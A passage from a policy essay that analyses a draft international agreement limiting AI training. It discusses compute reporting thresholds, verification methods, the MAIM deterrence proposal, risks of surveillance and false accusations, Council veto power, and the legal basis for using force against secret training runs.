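Earlier proposals set the reporting threshold far higher. An American executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, led to a proposed rule covering clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speed, more than 6,000 times the draft agreement's threshold. The rule would have burdened only a few companies, but it would have missed almost every private project small enough to hide. Baker and colleagues, whose 2025 study Rahman draws on, recommend six layers of verification, including whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work, so that a developer who defeated one would still face the others.

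Technical checks are improving too. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its conference papers describes software that recognises training from a chip's power and memory use without reading the data. Another paper proposes a device that would keep an encrypted record of everything entering or leaving a data centre. A third shows how inspectors could rerun a declared job and get exactly the same result. These checks would help against a company hiding a banned run among lawful ones, but they would not find an undeclared site. The summary also describes more than 20 ways to verify limits on research and identifies whistleblower protection as the easiest to adopt because it needs no new technology.

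Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different approach in March 2025. They expect states to sabotage any rival's AI project that threatens to give the rival dominance or to escape its control, and they hope that fear of sabotage will prevent a race. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. For terrorists and other rogue actors, they instead recommend non-proliferation, which involves tracking chips, guarding model weights against theft and building safeguards into models.

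There is good reason to treat governments and private developers differently. A government has a country to protect and can expect its rivals to be watching it. A company with visible assets may respond to threats similarly, but Aum's leaders were expecting the end of the world. Threatening punishment would achieve little against such a group, so governments would have to deny it the chips or stop the training run. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the sabotage plan depends on various assumptions but is "highly not crazy" if they hold. The plan clearly requires states to know about a project in time, and private projects may be smaller than the ones intelligence agencies look for.

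### Surveillance and false accusations

Enforcing the agreement against private actors would mean monitoring individuals. Governments could interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, that the main conferences draw about 70,000 attendees, and that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. A government worried about rival states could concentrate on the company staff, but concern about sects and criminals would tempt it to monitor all three groups.

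Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but they argue that the alternative is worse, because a private company might build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. They add that governments already carry out extensive surveillance and inspect nuclear sites, and that narrow powers and transparency would reduce the risk of abuse.

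The comparison with a private superintelligence will convince only those who think one is likely. The point about safeguards applies either way, but the draft contains few. It protects trade secrets and lets a researcher's home state supervise interviews, but it gives an accused person or company no right of appeal to the coalition. The agreement would also last indefinitely. Members could fix much of this in domestic law by requiring a judge's approval for searches and an expiry date for surveillance powers, though governments that already spy on their citizens would have no reason to add these limits.

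Some accusations would be wrong, just as police suspected an innocent man after the Matsumoto attack. The draft makes such mistakes more likely because it presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to create superintelligence. A start-up that miscounted its FLOP would have to rebut that presumption.

The number of innocent targets would depend on how good the tips were. In the invented banking example, 0.8% of bank alerts were real, so a coalition that used 20 inspections a year on such alerts would find a secret developer about once every six years. If it acted only on cases that a second, unrelated signal confirmed, 39% would be real and the same 20 inspections would find about eight a year. A government could compensate a company for a mistaken inspection, which would take a few days and perhaps expose some secrets. A mistaken military strike might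 kill people, and the Council would review it only afterwards.

### Power in two capitals

The Council could amend the agreement without other members' consent. A European or Indian company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to show its code and data to inspectors from the two countries where its strongest competitors are based. The inspectors could not take away data or storage devices, but they could remember what they had read. Scher and colleagues say that this arrangement reflects where power over AI already lies, that a small Council can act quickly, and that it could admit more members.

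Other states might accept this for the sake of safety, but they would have more trouble accepting that each Council member could protect its own companies with a veto. The draft could reduce the problem by letting a large majority of members order an inspection over one Council member's objection, but the United States and China would both find that hard to sign.

### Force on another state's territory

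As a last resort, the draft would let a member sabotage computers, seize chips or destroy a data centre in another country. Members would have to try sanctions and other measures first unless the case was urgent, limit the harm to civilians, and publish their reasons and the conditions under which they would stop. The draft bases this power on the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter.

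When the offender is private, the legal argument for using force usually depends on the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. It holds that a state under attack from a private group may use force in a country that will not or cannot stop the group. The United States relied on it in 2014 to justify strikes on Islamic State in Syria. Several Western governments have supported similar arguments, while other states, including Mexico and Brazil, have objected. In 2005 the International Court of Justice rejected Uganda's claim that its operations in the Congo were self-defence, but left open whether large attacks by a private group alone could justify force.

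Secret training fits the doctrine badly. Article 51 applies when an armed attack occurs, and some states extend it to imminent attacks. A training run is not an attack, and nobody could be sure beforehand that the model would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence might act too fast for anyone to wait. That could justify force against a project very close to superintelligence, but it is a poor argument for bombing a warehouse where a training run has passed 10^24 FLOP. Arcee legally passed that level in 2026 without harming anyone.

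Members could avoid part of the legal problem by consenting in advance, and the draft calls on them not to treat a proportionate action as aggression. Non-members would not have consented. The UN Security Council, which made Resolution 1540 binding on every state, could authorise force against them, but any permanent member could veto that.

The doctrine also groups together two kinds of host government that need different treatment. A government unable to act may welcome foreign technicians or police, while an unwilling one may need sanctions, as Cambodia apparently did. The draft lists trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council as steps to try before force. It omits the most obvious step against a private developer, which is to ask the host to cut off the electricity and send its own police, while offering help and setting a deadline of a day or two.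 Police could also arrest the staff and search for copies of the model, whereas an air strike on the chips might leave copies in another country untouched.
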